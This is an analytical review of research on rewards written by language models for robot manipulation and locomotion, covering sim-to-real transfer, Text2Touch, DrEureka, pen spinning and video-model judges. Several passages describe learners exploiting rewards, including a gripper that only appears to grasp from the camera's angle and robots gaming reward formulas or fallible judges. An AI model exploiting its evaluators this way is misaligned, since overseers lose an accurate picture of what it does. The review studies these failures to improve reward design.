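The other negatively correlated example is better evidence of novelty, although it involves a robot arm and not a hand. GPT-4's cabinet reward gives up to 1 for bringing the gripper to the handle and up to 1 for closing the fingers round it. It then adds $e^{20z}$, where $z$ is how far the drawer is open. This term is 1 when the drawer is shut, about 55 at 0.2, and about 2,400 at 0.39, which counts as success. An engineer might avoid such extreme values, and the prompt includes advice to use exponentials to keep rewards within a fixed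 range. But the steep increase helps with the task, because any further opening soon adds more than all the other terms combined.

For the Shadow Hand, the evidence is consistent with GPT-4's formula teaching the hand to hold the cube and turn it roughly towards the target, and the human-written success check then teaching it to finish quickly. A small experiment could test this by training the hand with the first reward as printed and with the absolute value in the right place, each with and without a success bonus. Five runs of each version, at about 35 minutes per run, would take less than 12 hours on one graphics processor. If the printed reward still reached eight or nine successes without a bonus, most of the skill would have come from GPT-4's formula despite its error. If successes stayed near one per attempt without the bonus, most of the later skill would have come from the success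 check.

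## Trials on physical hands

The language-model results described so far come from simulators. At least two projects have also run policies trained on model-written rewards on physical hands, though neither spun a pen. *Text2Touch* (Field and colleagues) turned household objects with an Allegro Hand, and *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) turned a cube with a low-cost hand. In both, policies trained on model-written rewards turned the object further, on average, than those trained on a human-written reward.

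### Why a simulated skill may not transfer

Contact is especially hard to simulate. Fast simulators usually treat fingers and objects as perfectly rigid, so a contact force can jump from zero to its full value in one step. A real fingertip flattens, sticks and slides. Motors also cause errors, because the same command can produce a different torque in a real joint than in a simulated one. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) says that simulation training has spread less widely in manipulation than in walking robots because simulators model touch sensors and motors poorly. According to *Rapid Learning of Dexterous In-Hand Pen Writing through Real-Time Jacobian Estimation* (2026), modern simulators can't fully reproduce the contacts a hand needs to write with a pen held in its fingers.

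Training can make these errors worse, because a learner will exploit any quirk of the simulator that raises its reward. Ma and colleagues note that a robot can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting its motors or moving unnaturally. A search that ranks rewards by simulated score therefore tends to discard terms that keep the movement gentle. When they ran a policy from plain Eureka on a real four-legged robot, the robot didn't walk at all.

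The usual remedy is domain randomisation, which gives each simulated robot slightly different physical properties, such as friction, mass and motor strength. A policy that works across the whole range is more likely to work on the real robot, whose exact values nobody knows. If the range is too narrow, the real robot may fall outside it, and if it is too wide, the policy may learn little or become overcautious.

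*DexSim2Real* (2026) illustrates how large the gap between simulation and hardware can be. On its in-hand task, plain randomisation produced a success rate of 65.3% in simulation and 32.1% on the robot. The paper's own method, which uses foundation models to guide the randomisation, reached 81.4% and 71.2%. Its comparison with DrEureka needs some caution, because the paper describes its gains as largest on contact-rich tasks such as in-hand rotation but reports a gain of 9.4 points there, less than its average of 13.1.

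### Teachers and students

Randomisation doesn't help with missing privileged information, such as the object's exact position and speed. The common solution is to train two policies. The teacher learns by reinforcement learning in simulation, with full access to the state. The student then learns to copy the teacher's actions from the signals that the real hand will have, such as joint angles and touch. In *Text2Touch* the student takes in the last 30 steps of these signals, or 1.5 seconds, and training minimises

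$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,\lVert \pi_{\text{student}}(o_{t-29},\dots,o_t) - \pi_{\text{teacher}}(s_t)\rVert^2\right]$$

where $s_t$ is the full simulated state and $o_t$ is what the sensors report. This copying is called distillation. The history matters because a single reading says little about the object, while a second or so of touches and joint movements can reveal roughly where it is and how it is turning.

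Distillation does not use the reward, so a reward written by a language model can influence the physical hand only through what the teacher policy learned from it.

Some projects also train the student with a reward after it has learned to copy the teacher. In *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026), the teacher observed the object's position, which the physical hand could not sense. The student learned to copy the teacher using only joint positions and joint targets, then practised further with PPO under domain randomisation. The researchers ran the student on the physical hand without more training and tested it on 15 new objects. The reward followed the human-written scheme of Handa and colleagues.

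### How Text2Touch searched for rewards

Field and colleagues chose a harder task than turning a cube on an open palm. The Allegro Hand has to hold the object in its fingertips, clear of the palm, and rotate it about one of three perpendicular axes. It does this with the palm facing up and also facing down, when only the fingers keep the object from falling. The fingertips are TacTip sensors, which are soft pads with a camera inside that films how the skin deforms.

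People designed the training curriculum. The environment places each target a small turn ahead of the last one, and sets the next target when the object gets close enough. An attempt ends after 30 seconds, or earlier if the object strays too far from the target, tilts away from the axis or loses contact with every fingertip. The success score is the number of targets reached. Field and colleagues kept this curriculum fixed to isolate the effect of the reward.

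The task description also gives the language model some help in writing the reward. It asks for repositioning "by re-grasping or finger gaiting" and explains that the hand must break contacts with the object and make new ones elsewhere on it. Field and colleagues chose this wording after finding that simpler descriptions were unclear and more detailed ones contained too much human bias.

They compared five language models and four versions of the prompt:

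1. In each search, a model wrote four reward programs in each of five rounds, for a total of 20.
2. Each program got a screening run of 150 million simulation steps, under 2% of full training.
3. They ran five searches for each combination of model and prompt, which gave 100 programs per combination and 2,000 overall.
4. They took the best program from each combination and trained it from scratch five times, for 8 billion steps each time.

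The short screening run makes the search practical, but it favours rewards that produce fast early learning and would miss one that starts slowly and ends higher. On a desktop computer with one RTX 4090 graphics card, a search took about 24 hours and a full training run about 12. Even with the short screening runs, the full comparison would have taken about 150 days on that machine alone, though the team also used a university cluster.

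### Two changes to the prompt

Eureka's original prompt failed with all five models. Field and colleagues made two changes to it: the list of variable names and types, and a success bonus and failure penalty that the model could scale. The table shows the most full rotations per attempt in simulation, with the solve rate in brackets.

| Language model | Original prompt | Variable list only | Scalable bonus and penalty only | Both changes |
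|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.17 (0%) | 0.17 (0%) | 0.10 (0%) | 5.46 (84%) |
| o3-mini | 0.18 (0%) | 0.17 (0%) | 0.17 (0%) | 5.38 (28%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.17 (0%) | 0.10 (0%) | 0.04 (0%) | 5.48 (31%) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 0.18 (0%) | 0.02 (0%) | 5.42 (10%) | 5.41 (10%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.15 (0%) | 0.16 (0%) | 5.26 (16%) | 5.08 (16%) |

The solve rate appears to be the share of reward programs that produced a policy with more than one success. The paper defines it as a share of episodes, but a policy that succeeded in 10% of episodes could hardly average more than five rotations in 30 seconds.

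Three of the models needed both the variable list and the scalable bonus and penalty, while Llama and DeepSeek-R1 did just as well without the list. No model succeeded without the bonus and penalty, and Field and colleagues conclude that success was impossible without them.

That conclusion goes a little too far. The five best rewards multiply the environment's success bonus by 5, 20, 25, 35 and 50. Field and colleagues don't give the size of the fixed bonus they used with the original prompt, so it may have been too small, and a fixed bonus 25 times larger might have worked too. They also don't test a reward with only the bonus and the penalty, which would show how much the models' own terms contributed.

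### Similar skill, very different solve rates

With both changes, the five models' best results all fall between 5.08 and 5.48 rotations, a spread of about 8%, while their solve rates range from 10% to 84%. The choice of language model therefore affected how often the model wrote a usable reward much more than it affected the skill that the best reward produced. Field and colleagues also tested o1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, which reached between 5.33 and 5.49 rotations.

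The main drawback of a low solve rate is the extra computing time. If one reward in ten works and the candidates are independent, a search of 20 candidates finds at least one that works about 88% of the time. The solve rate also doesn't obviously track general ability, since o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, the two models trained for extended reasoning, fell well short of GPT-4o.

The skill may have been similar partly because every learner trained in the same simulator with the same PPO settings, followed the same sequence of nearby targets, and received a bonus from the same human-written check.

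GPT-4o's best reward is a striking example of how much these shared parts can do. In simplified notation, it is

$$r = 0.5\,e^{-0.8p} + 0.3\,e^{-3\lVert q\rVert} + \ln(1+0.5c) + \ln(1+0.7g) + 25B - P$$

Here $p$ is the object's distance from its target position, $c$ is the number of fingertips touching it, and $g$ is the number of contacts at a good angle. $B$ and $P$ are the environment's success bonus and failure penalty. The second term should reward turning the object toward its target orientation, and $q$ is the quaternion for the remaining rotation. But GPT-4o used the length of $q$, which is 1 for every rotation, so the term is always about 0.015 and gives the learner no guidance.

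In the formula that GPT-4o wrote, only the bonus for reaching a target depends on the object's orientation, and people wrote the check that awards it. The other terms reward holding the object in place with as many fingertips as possible, which if anything discourages lifting a finger to regrip. The policy still reached 5.46 rotations, probably because the next target is always close, unlike the random targets of the Shadow Hand cube task, so an untrained hand that holds the object and makes small random movements will sometimes reach it by accident.

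So GPT-4o contributed the grasp and a weight of 25 to this reward, while the turning came from the human-written check and curriculum. The other four winning programs contain working orientation terms but produced about the same number of rotations. This supports the suspicion, raised by Eureka's printed rewards, that a policy can learn much of a skill from a success check inside the training reward.

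### The human-written reward in simulation

Field and colleagues compared these rewards with the human-written one from *AnyRotate*, an earlier project on the same task. In simulation, the best policy trained with the human-written reward managed 4.92 rotations, about 10% fewer than GPT-4o's and Gemini's best policies. It held the object longer, for 27.2 seconds on average against 22.9 to 24.4 for the language models' best policies, but it took about 5.5 seconds per rotation, compared with about 4.5 for GPT-4o's.

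In the printed code, the human-written reward penalises rotation above a chosen top speed, high torque and mechanical work. The models' rewards contain no speed limit this strict, although one of DeepSeek-R1's intermediate versions had a mild speed term. Counting rotations in a fixed time favours faster policies, so part of the models' lead probably reflects the human choice to limit speed. The models also benefited from selection, since each winning program was the best of 100.

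Field and colleagues report that the model-written rewards are also far simpler than the human-written one, with 24 to 43 lines of code compared with 111, and 5 to 12 variables compared with 66. The models' rewards do have fewer terms, but these counts exaggerate the difference. The human-written function also determines when an attempt ends, tests for success, counts rotations and records about twenty quantities for monitoring. The models' functions receive the results of the success and failure tests as inputs.

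### Results on the tactile hand

For the physical trials, Field and colleagues distilled the best teacher from each reward into a student that received only joint and touch signals. In simulation with new object shapes, the students trained from model-written rewards averaged 2.47 to 2.68 rotations, compared with 2.44 for the student from the human-written reward, so their lead on new shapes was already small before the physical trials. With heavier objects, they averaged 3.02 to 3.38 rotations, compared with 2.94 for the student from the human-written reward.

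They then chose Gemini's student for its rotation count, GPT-4o's for its solve rate and DeepSeek-R1's for keeping hold of the object longest after distillation. The test objects were ten household items weighing 10 to 89 grams, including plastic fruit, a tin and a rubber duck. The table shows the average number of full rotations per attempt, with each attempt limited to 30 seconds.

| Palm and axis | Human-written | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | DeepSeek-R1 |
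|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up, z | 1.42 | 2.34 | 2.12 | 2.45 |
| Down, z | 0.96 | 1.67 | 1.19 | 1.00 |
| Up, y | 1.04 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Down, y | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 1.78 |
| Up, x | 1.23 | 0.92 | 1.47 | 1.08 |
| Down, x | 0.65 | 0.73 | 1.31 | 0.92 |
| Average | 0.99 | 1.18 | 1.28 | 1.37 |
| Seconds before the attempt ended | 20.0 | 20.7 | 23.8 | 25.1 |

The rewards written by GPT-4o, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 all averaged higher than the human-written one. The human-written reward beat all three only for rotation about the y axis with the palm up, by less than a tenth of a turn. It also beat the GPT-4o and Gemini rewards for rotation about y with the palm down, and the GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 rewards for rotation about x with the palm up.

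The leads in the averages are uneven across conditions. GPT-4o's lead comes entirely from the z axis. Over the other four conditions, its policy averaged 0.78 rotations, against 0.90 for the human-written reward. For DeepSeek-R1, two conditions, palm up about z and palm down about y, account for 96% of the lead. The table gives no spread, and each column comes from one distilled policy, so a different training run could change the order. The results are good evidence that model-written rewards can produce a policy that works on this hand, but weaker evidence that they produce a better one than the human-written reward does.

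All the policies also performed much worse on the real hand than in simulation. In simulation, the teacher policy trained with GPT-4o's reward code made 5.46 rotations, and its student made 2.62 on new shapes. The same student made 1.18 on the real hand. The test objects differ, so not all of the decline comes from the move to hardware.

The policy from the human-written reward was the steadiest in simulation but lost the object soonest on the real hand. Field and colleagues suggest that rigid simulated contacts produce brittle touch signals, while the soft TacTip pads respond smoothly. Unlike the slower policy from the human-written reward, the policies from model-written rewards had learned to move fast and react to tiny changes in contact. In simulation this sometimes made them fail, but on the real hand it may have helped them detect a slip early and regrip.

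This hypothesis is plausible, but they don't test it. GPT-4o's student lasted only 0.7 seconds longer than the student from the human-written reward, so the reversal depends mainly on the other two. DeepSeek-R1's student had also nearly caught up in simulation, where it held heavier objects for 22.7 seconds, compared with 23.0 for the human-written reward's student. Removing the speed limit from the human-written reward would be a direct test. If its policy also became steadier on hardware, speed would be the likely cause, regardless of who wrote the reward.

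The set-up probably favoured the human-written reward in one respect, because Field and colleagues kept AnyRotate's distillation and hardware settings unchanged. They acknowledge that they tested only one kind of task on one robot hand, and that testing takes a lot of human effort, such as putting dropped objects back.

### DrEureka and the LEAP Hand

DrEureka gives the language model a second job. GPT-4 writes the reward and also chooses the domain randomisation:

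1. GPT-4 writes rewards through Eureka's usual search, with an added instruction to include terms for safe and smooth movement.
2. A program runs the resulting policy in simulators with one physical setting changed at a time, and records the range over which the policy still succeeds.
3. GPT-4 reads these ranges, then decides which settings to randomise and how widely. It does this 16 times.
4. Ma and colleagues train policies with each of the 16 configurations and test all of them on the real robot.

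The hand task used the LEAP Hand, which has three fingers, a thumb and 16 joints. The hand had 20 seconds to turn a cube as far as it could, sensing only its current and past joint angles. The human-designed baseline used the reward and randomisation from the hand's existing training code.

| Configuration | Rotation (radians) | Full turns | Time before a fall (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-designed | 3.24 ± 1.66 | 0.52 | 20.0 |
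| DrEureka, average of 16 | 4.67 ± 3.55 | 0.74 | 16.3 |
| DrEureka, best of 16 | 9.39 ± 4.15 | 1.49 | 20.0 |

DrEureka's best policy made 2.9 times as many rotations as the human-designed one, which is 190% more, not "nearly 300% more" as Ma and colleagues claim in their introduction. The average is a better guide to what a user would get, because Ma and colleagues could not identify the best configuration before testing all 16 on hardware. On average, DrEureka's policies turned the cube 44% further than the human-designed one but dropped it sooner.

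Some of the best configuration's lead is probably luck. If all 16 configurations were equally good and each result averaged three independent runs with the spread in the table, the best result would still be expected to reach about 8.3 radians. More runs per configuration would reduce the effect of luck. Retesting only the best configuration would give an unbiased figure for its performance.

The hand experiment also can't separate the effect of GPT-4's reward from that of its randomisation, because both changed at once. Ma and colleagues did separate the two effects on a four-legged robot. With the human-designed randomisation, GPT-4's reward produced a speed of 1.35 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for the fully human-designed version. GPT-4's own randomisation raised the average to 1.66, so most of the gain on that robot came from the choice of randomisation.

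The safety instruction also mattered there. Without randomisation, a robot trained on plain Eureka's reward couldn't walk, while one trained on the reward written with the safety instruction reached 1.21 metres per second. People supplied that instruction because they knew what tends to go wrong on hardware, and GPT-4 chose the reward terms and their weights.

The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) reports that DrEureka matches human-designed configurations for dexterous manipulation. This is a fair summary of the average result on the LEAP Hand.

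### Spinning a real pen

Eureka's pen spinning was demonstrated only in simulation. In 2024, *Lessons from Learning to Spin “Pens”* reported continuous spinning of pen-like objects on a physical Allegro Hand, using a human-written reward function. The function rewards rotation speed about the vertical axis and penalises wasted effort and a tilted pen. The idea of a tilt penalty came from Charlesworth and Montana's work on simulated pen spinning.

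The teacher received privileged information, including the pen's shape, mass and friction and the touches on each fingertip. The researchers also designed six starting grasps, modelled on moments in human pen spinning, and began practice from variations of them. With only one starting grasp, the teacher never learned to let go of the pen and grip it again, and the pen didn't complete a full turn.

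Ordinary distillation then failed. A student with only joint signals dropped the pen within a few steps, even in simulation. A student that also used vision did reasonably well in simulation, but on the real hand it typically turned the pen 90 degrees and dropped it.

To solve this, the researchers picked 15 of the teacher's long simulated spins and replayed the recorded commands on the real hand without any feedback. For each of three objects, they kept the first 15 attempts that turned it more than a full circle. They trained a joint-sensing student on a large set of the teacher's simulated motions, then fine-tuned it on the 45 real successes and tested it on ten objects, seven of them new. The table gives averages over the ten objects, where success means at least half a turn.

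| Method | Average rotation (radians) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation with vision | 1.61 | 3% |
| Simulated motions only | 2.09 | 24% |
| Real trajectories only | 2.25 | 32% |
| Blind replay | 3.02 | 47% |
| Simulated motions, then real trajectories | 3.70 | 65% |

The best method averaged about 0.6 of a turn, so the "multiple revolutions" in the paper's abstract describe the better attempts, not the typical one. When the researchers started three of the new objects from random stable grasps, the method succeeded in 74% to 82% of trials, compared with 34% to 54% for blind replay.

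Without the tilt penalty, the simulated spin looked much the same at first glance, but the pen tilted at certain moments and the motion hardly ever worked on the real hand. If a language model wrote the reward for this task, a search that ranked candidates by rotations in simulation would probably not favor those with the penalty. Someone would have to include tilt in the success score, warn the language model about it, or test candidates on the hand.

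The replay method could be used unchanged with a teacher trained on a model-written reward. Researchers could train such a teacher, replay its spins on the same hand and count how many turn the pen a full circle, to test whether its motions are realistic enough to transfer.

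## Experiments without a programmed success score

Most of the results so far depend on a programmed success score, but some goals are hard to program. Ma and colleagues give the example of running in a stable gait, which most people recognise on sight but few could define in terms of joint angles. For goals like this, researchers have replaced the score with a person or model that observes the robot. Much of the evidence comes from robots that walk and run, so it applies only indirectly to robot hands.

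### Four comments on a running humanoid

Ma and colleagues tried working without a programmed success score on a simulated humanoid. GPT-4 wrote one reward per round instead of 16, and a person's written comment replaced the reward reflection. The person commented four times, so the search used five rewards, compared with up to 400 for a usual Eureka result.

| Round | What GPT-4 wrote or changed | What the person commented on |
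|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reward for forward speed, with penalties for effort, joints at their limits and falling | A "forward squat jump" |
| 2 | New terms for alternating legs, jumping and an upright torso | A "duck walk" with a very low torso |
| 3 | Double weight on the upright term, a reward for height, a penalty for a low torso | Hopping on one foot |
| 4 | New terms for using both legs equally and against fast rotation; both height terms gone | The missing low-torso penalty |
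| 5 | Low-torso penalty restored | No further comment |

The printed code shows why the first three rewards allowed these gaits. The first has no term for the legs, so jumping forwards earns as much as running at the same speed. The upright term in the second measures only how far the torso tilts, so a humanoid can duck-walk, crouching with a vertical torso, and still get the full upright reward. The third discourages crouching by replacing the reward for a step with −1 whenever the torso drops below a height of 1, and then adding the height. It still allows hopping on one foot, because the humanoid keeps its torso high and vertical while moving forwards.

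By then, GPT-4 had written two terms to discourage hopping, but neither could have worked as intended. The term for alternating legs is the difference between the first two joint positions in the list of observations. The paper lists the joints of a similar humanoid in order, and the first two are both in the waist. If the order is the same here, GPT-4 was rewarding the robot for bending and twisting at the waist. The jumping penalty adds up the results of its test over all the simulated humanoids and subtracts that total from each one's reward, so a humanoid that jumps loses no more than one that runs.

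Even so, the person reported after round 2 that the legs were alternating. This may have been luck, since each reward got only one training run. It also shows the limits of judging a gait by watching it, because a viewer can see that the gait is wrong without finding the bug, and can miss a bug entirely if the gait looks right.

The first three comments required only the ability to recognise bad running. Ma and colleagues deliberately kept the language colloquial so that no expertise would be needed. The fourth comment was about the reward rather than the video, and the person had to notice that a penalty from the previous round was missing. They could do this without reading code, because GPT-4 ended each reply with a sentence listing what the reward encouraged and penalised. The low torso penalty appears in the list for round 3 but not in the one for round 4.

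The person giving feedback didn't need to be able to run or program, but they had to say which part of the body was at fault. That is easy for running because everyone has seen a lot of it. It would be harder for a spinning pen, because most viewers can tell that the pen fell but not that the ring finger let go too early.

GPT-4 also had a good start on the humanoid task because the benchmark measures success by forward speed, which was one of the variables GPT-4 could use. Its first reward already used forward speed, so the comments were only needed to correct the robot's style of movement. In the cube task, no single variable is as close to the success score.

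### Twenty viewers

Ma and colleagues then showed 20 students two videos in random order, one of the final policy and one of the best policy from the usual automatic search. The students had varying familiarity with reinforcement learning, and none had worked on the project. Fifteen preferred the final policy, which came from human comments, although it ran about 26% slower than the other (a speed of 5.58 against 7.53).

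The task description was for the humanoid to run as fast as possible. The automatic search produced the faster policy, which therefore had the higher success score, but three quarters of the viewers preferred the other policy, whose gait Ma and colleagues describe as safer and more stable.

If viewers had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would turn up about 4% of the time, so the preference between these two gaits is probably real. But all 20 people judged the same pair of policies, so their votes are only weak evidence that a search guided by comments would usually produce a gait people prefer. Repeating the experiment with several independent searches would take little compute, because each search needs only a handful of training runs.

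### Choosing between videos

In *ICPL*, Yu, Tan and colleagues ask people only for preferences, not for comments that identify a particular fault, such as "the torso is very low." A language model writes a set of reward functions, a program trains a policy on each, and people compare videos of the results. Their preferences go into the language model's prompt, with a request for better rewards.

An appendix, which HackerNoon reprints, records how one volunteer judged six humanoid policies in the first round without knowing their scores:

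| Video | Score | Volunteer's judgement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.593 | Spinning |
| 1 | 2.744 | Slightly slower |
| 2 | 4.520 | Best |
| 3 | 0.192 | Spinning, and the worst |
| 4 | 2.517 | Slightly slower |
| 5 | 5.937 | Faster |

The volunteer correctly separated the spinning, slower and faster humanoids but made one mistake, choosing video 2 over video 5. The mistake mattered because the search carries the favourite forward, and video 2 scored 24% below the best. This suggests that a person can easily spot failures but may struggle to rank good policies, which becomes necessary more often as the search improves. However, this result comes from only one volunteer in one round.

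Most comparisons of this kind are too slow to repeat many times with people. According to *Scientists Use Human Preferences to Train AI Agents 30x Faster*, which reproduces part of the paper, the first experiments therefore used noise-free simulated preferences, presumably taken from the task's own score. These experiments can show whether a language model can improve a reward from preferences alone, but not whether people would give the right preferences, since real viewers may be unable to rank two videos, or may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

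People then repeated the same tasks and did one more, making a humanoid jump like a real human, which had no clear reward function. The test tasks are Eureka's nine Isaac tasks, including the two cube tasks, so ICPL is more relevant to hands than the humanoid experiment is.

*REvolve* (2025) also relies on people. In *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe it as using human feedback to turn people's implicit knowledge into explicit reward functions.

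### What a camera leaves out

Training from people's judgements of video predates reward code written by language models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people to compare video clips of its behaviour. OpenAI's post about the work also described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead positioned its gripper so that it only appeared, from the camera's angle, to be holding the object.

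The trick works because an image has no depth. In a simple camera model, a point at a distance $Z$ in front of the lens, and $X$ and $Y$ to the side and above, appears in the image at

$$\left(\frac{fX}{Z},\ \frac{fY}{Z}\right)$$

where $f$ is the focal length. Every point on the same line of sight has the same image position. A gripper 50 centimetres from the camera can therefore cover an object at 60 centimetres and seem to touch it, even though there is a gap of 10 centimetres between them. The learner doesn't have to intend any deception. If viewers approve of clips in which the two overlap, training makes such clips more common, and lining up with an object is easier than grasping it.

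A success check that uses simulator state can't make this mistake, because it computes the gap directly from the three-dimensional positions. It can also include contact forces, which a video doesn't show. A second camera at right angles to the first would expose this trick, although the fingers may still hide the object from both.

A programmed check that uses exact state avoids perception errors, but its definition of success can still be wrong. The two-handed kettle check, for example, passes a policy that pours no water, which someone watching a video would notice at once. People and programmed checks tend to miss different things, so it is better to use both where possible.

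### A video-language model as the judge

Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues (2026), in *ROOT*, gave the watching to a video-language model, which takes in video and text and produces text. Their search works as follows:

1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reward, and a program trains a new policy on it with PPO.
2. The simulator renders the policy from several angles. Gemini 3.1 Pro describes what the robot does and how this differs from the request.
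3. The program stores the reward, the policy, the training numbers and the description in a tree, under the reward that it revised.
4. Claude, prompted in turn to propose, criticise and decide, picks a stored reward and a change to make to it.

When the budget runs out, the program selects a policy by comparing the stored descriptions, which a model wrote from the videos. The records also contain some quantitative measurements, so the search isn't entirely free of programmed measures.

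The seven tasks involve simulated walking, running and hopping robots. Five require a specific gait, such as a trot, in which diagonally opposite legs move together. After the search, Sadikoglu and colleagues evaluated each policy in two ways. A program computed an accuracy score from the simulator's state, mainly by checking which feet touched the ground together. Three other video-language models rated the behaviour from 1 to 5, using videos from three angles and some facts from the simulator.

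The table shows three of the gaits. CARD and LAPP are other methods of reward design. LAPP learns its reward from a language model's preferences between recordings of states and actions, and in this test it had no programmed reward.

| Method | Trot: rating | Trot: accuracy | Canter: rating | Canter: accuracy | Crab crawl: rating | Crab crawl: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 4.67 | 79.6% | 2.78 | 0.8% | 2.56 | 1.8% |
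| Text2Reward | 4.50 | 78.1% | 2.72 | 67.8% | 2.72 | 65.2% |
| Language to Rewards | 4.61 | 9.8% | 2.22 | 1.4% | 3.67 | 32.3% |
| CARD | 4.67 | 79.5% | 3.50 | 19.1% | 2.56 | 1.4% |
| LAPP | 3.94 | 0.0% | 3.22 | 70.8% | 3.39 | 31.2% |
| ROOT | 4.67 | 86.8% | 3.61 | 70.5% | 4.44 | 47.7% |

One way to measure agreement is to check, for every pair of policies for the same gait, whether the one with the higher rating also has the higher accuracy. Across all five gaits, 67 pairs have different ratings, and the higher-rated policy is more accurate in 53 of them (79%). Guessing would be right about half the time, so the ratings help identify the better policy.

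The ratings are much less reliable as a test of whether a policy does the task. On the trotting task, the *Language to Rewards* policy has an accuracy of 9.8% and a rating of 4.61, nearly the same as ROOT's 4.67. LAPP's policy has an accuracy of zero and a rating of 3.94. A search that accepted any policy rated above 4.5 would have accepted the *Language to Rewards* policy. The raters made these mistakes even though they had three camera angles and facts from the simulator.

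Part of the disagreement may come from the accuracy measure. For the trot, it multiplies four scores, for staying up, matching the commanded speed, coordinating the feet and moving smoothly. A robot that trots well at the wrong speed could therefore score close to zero. For the crab crawl, the program counts a foot as touching the ground when it is less than 5 centimetres up, so a foot that passes just above the ground without landing can count as a step. Human viewers also preferred ROOT's crab crawl to those of the other methods taken together, although Text2Reward had a higher accuracy. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that the ratings alone can't establish that the coordination is correct and should be read alongside the other measures.

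Across three gaits, viewers preferred ROOT in 51% to 63% of comparisons with the other methods. These margins are smaller than one would expect, since several of the competing policies had accuracies below 20%. If viewers had to choose one of the two videos, 51% is barely better than chance. Either people also find these gaits hard to judge, or they were judging something that the accuracy doesn't measure.

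ROOT has or ties for the highest rating on six of the seven tasks, but has the highest accuracy on only two of the five gaits. One possible reason is that one video-language model guided its search and three others rated the results. Using different models for the search and the evaluation prevents ROOT from simply optimizing for one rater. But if all four models fail to detect the same faults, a policy with those faults would still get a high rating.

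### How much the watching helped

Sadikoglu and colleagues also tested ROOT with parts removed on three of the gaits. Average accuracy was 51.2% with all parts, 10.7% without the records of earlier attempts, and 1.9% without the records or the video feedback.

Removing the history caused the larger drop, but the history includes the model's descriptions of earlier videos, so some of its value comes from the judge. No version was tested with the history but without the videos. The gain of about 9 points from watching the videos was therefore measured only in a search that carries nothing over between rounds, and it could be larger or smaller in the full method.

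### Exploiting the reward

In their introduction, Sadikoglu and colleagues describe how a robot told to trot might pull itself along with its front legs, drag the hind ones, and still collect most of a reward for forward motion. Something similar happened with the humanoid's squat jump and duck walk, and the loophole is visible in the printed rewards.

The low accuracies in the table are more ambiguous. Eureka's 0.8% on canter might come from a policy that found an easier way to collect the reward, or from one that never learned to collect much reward. Telling these apart requires reward and accuracy curves from the same training run. If the reward rises while the measured accuracy stays flat, the policy is exploiting the reward. Because these tasks were given as text descriptions, Eureka may also have run without its usual success score.

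### Rewards from single frames

A model can also judge during training instead of after it. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, adapted a vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to score individual camera frames while a robot learns. They trained three versions:

- one compares two frames and gives +1 if the later one is closer to the goal, or −1 if it is further away;
- one estimates progress on a scale from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1;
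- one decides whether the task is complete.

Wu and colleagues took videos from 24 sources, including recordings of human hands handling objects, and measured progress by how far through its video each frame came, without labelling any frames by hand. A frame halfway through counts as 0.5, whatever it shows.

On videos outside the training set, the adapted progress model gave exactly the right label 13.9% of the time and came within 0.2 of it 50.6% of the time. The original model's figures were 13.1% and 42.0%. Both models' accuracy is low. If the test frames are spread evenly over the 11 labels, a program that always answers 0.5 would come within 0.2 of the right label about 45% of the time. Its average error would be 0.27, smaller than the adapted model's 0.30.

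The model can still be useful, because noisy answers that tend to rise as the task advances give a learner some guidance, which a constant answer would not. The labels are also imperfect, since time keeps passing when a robot pauses halfway and makes no progress. The version that compares pairs of frames has a rank correlation of 0.296 with their true order. If it gave an answer for every pair, this would correspond to choosing the later frame about 65% of the time.

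These judgements were still good enough to improve policies. Wu and colleagues used PPO to further train policies that had learned by imitation on simulated manipulation tasks. All three versions raised the average success rate. The progress model did best of the three, but not as well as a reward computed from exact simulator state. On four tasks with physical robots, they used the progress scores to weight each piece of recorded experience, and this worked better than ordinary imitation on every task.

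Two of the reward formulas can be exploited even if the judge never makes a mistake. The comparing version gives the same reward for a small advance as for a large one, so a robot could creep forwards over nine comparisons, slip back to the start in one, and gain 8 points per cycle. The progress version rewards the robot at every step for being near the goal. If success ends the attempt, a robot that waits at a progress score of 0.9 can collect more reward than one that finishes, just as a hand could by holding a cube slightly off target.

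Zhang and colleagues avoid both problems by paying only for changes in progress. With $\Phi(s)$ for the progress in state $s$, which a function written by a language model estimates, their reward is

$$\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t) + \text{success bonus}$$

As with the progress terms in OpenAI's 2018 reward, moving forwards and then back adds no net reward, ignoring discounting. Zhang and colleagues also restate a known theorem that adding the progress terms doesn't change which policies are best under the success bonus alone, so a poor progress function can slow learning but can't make the wrong behaviour optimal. Their method still needs a programmed check to award the bonus. If a fallible judge awarded it instead, a policy that exploited the judge's mistakes could be optimal, and the progress terms wouldn't change that.

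### Judging a hand

ROOT's tasks all involve locomotion, and Sadikoglu and colleagues leave manipulation to future work. Held objects are harder to judge by eye. A plain pen looks the same as it rolls about its long axis. If its two ends are alike, it also looks the same after half a turn end over end, so a judge that receives one frame per half turn would see a stationary pen. A plain cube has 24 orientations that look identical, and the fingers hide much of the object.

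In a simulator, researchers can solve most of this by colouring the faces, adding cameras or making the fingers transparent. They could also give numbers from the simulator to the judge, as Sadikoglu and colleagues did for their raters. But choosing which numbers to provide and how to summarise them is much of the work of writing a success score.

The success bonus is a bigger obstacle than ranking finished policies. A person can rank Eureka's 80 candidates after watching a one-minute video of each, which takes 80 minutes. Deciding when to give the bonus during training would take far too many judgements. Field and colleagues trained each final policy on their tactile hand task for 8 billion steps. A model that judged 100 frames a second would need about two and a half years to cover one such run. Wu and colleagues reduce the number of judgements by asking for one every several steps and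 holding the reward constant in between. Even at one judgement per 100 steps, judging the run would take nine days.

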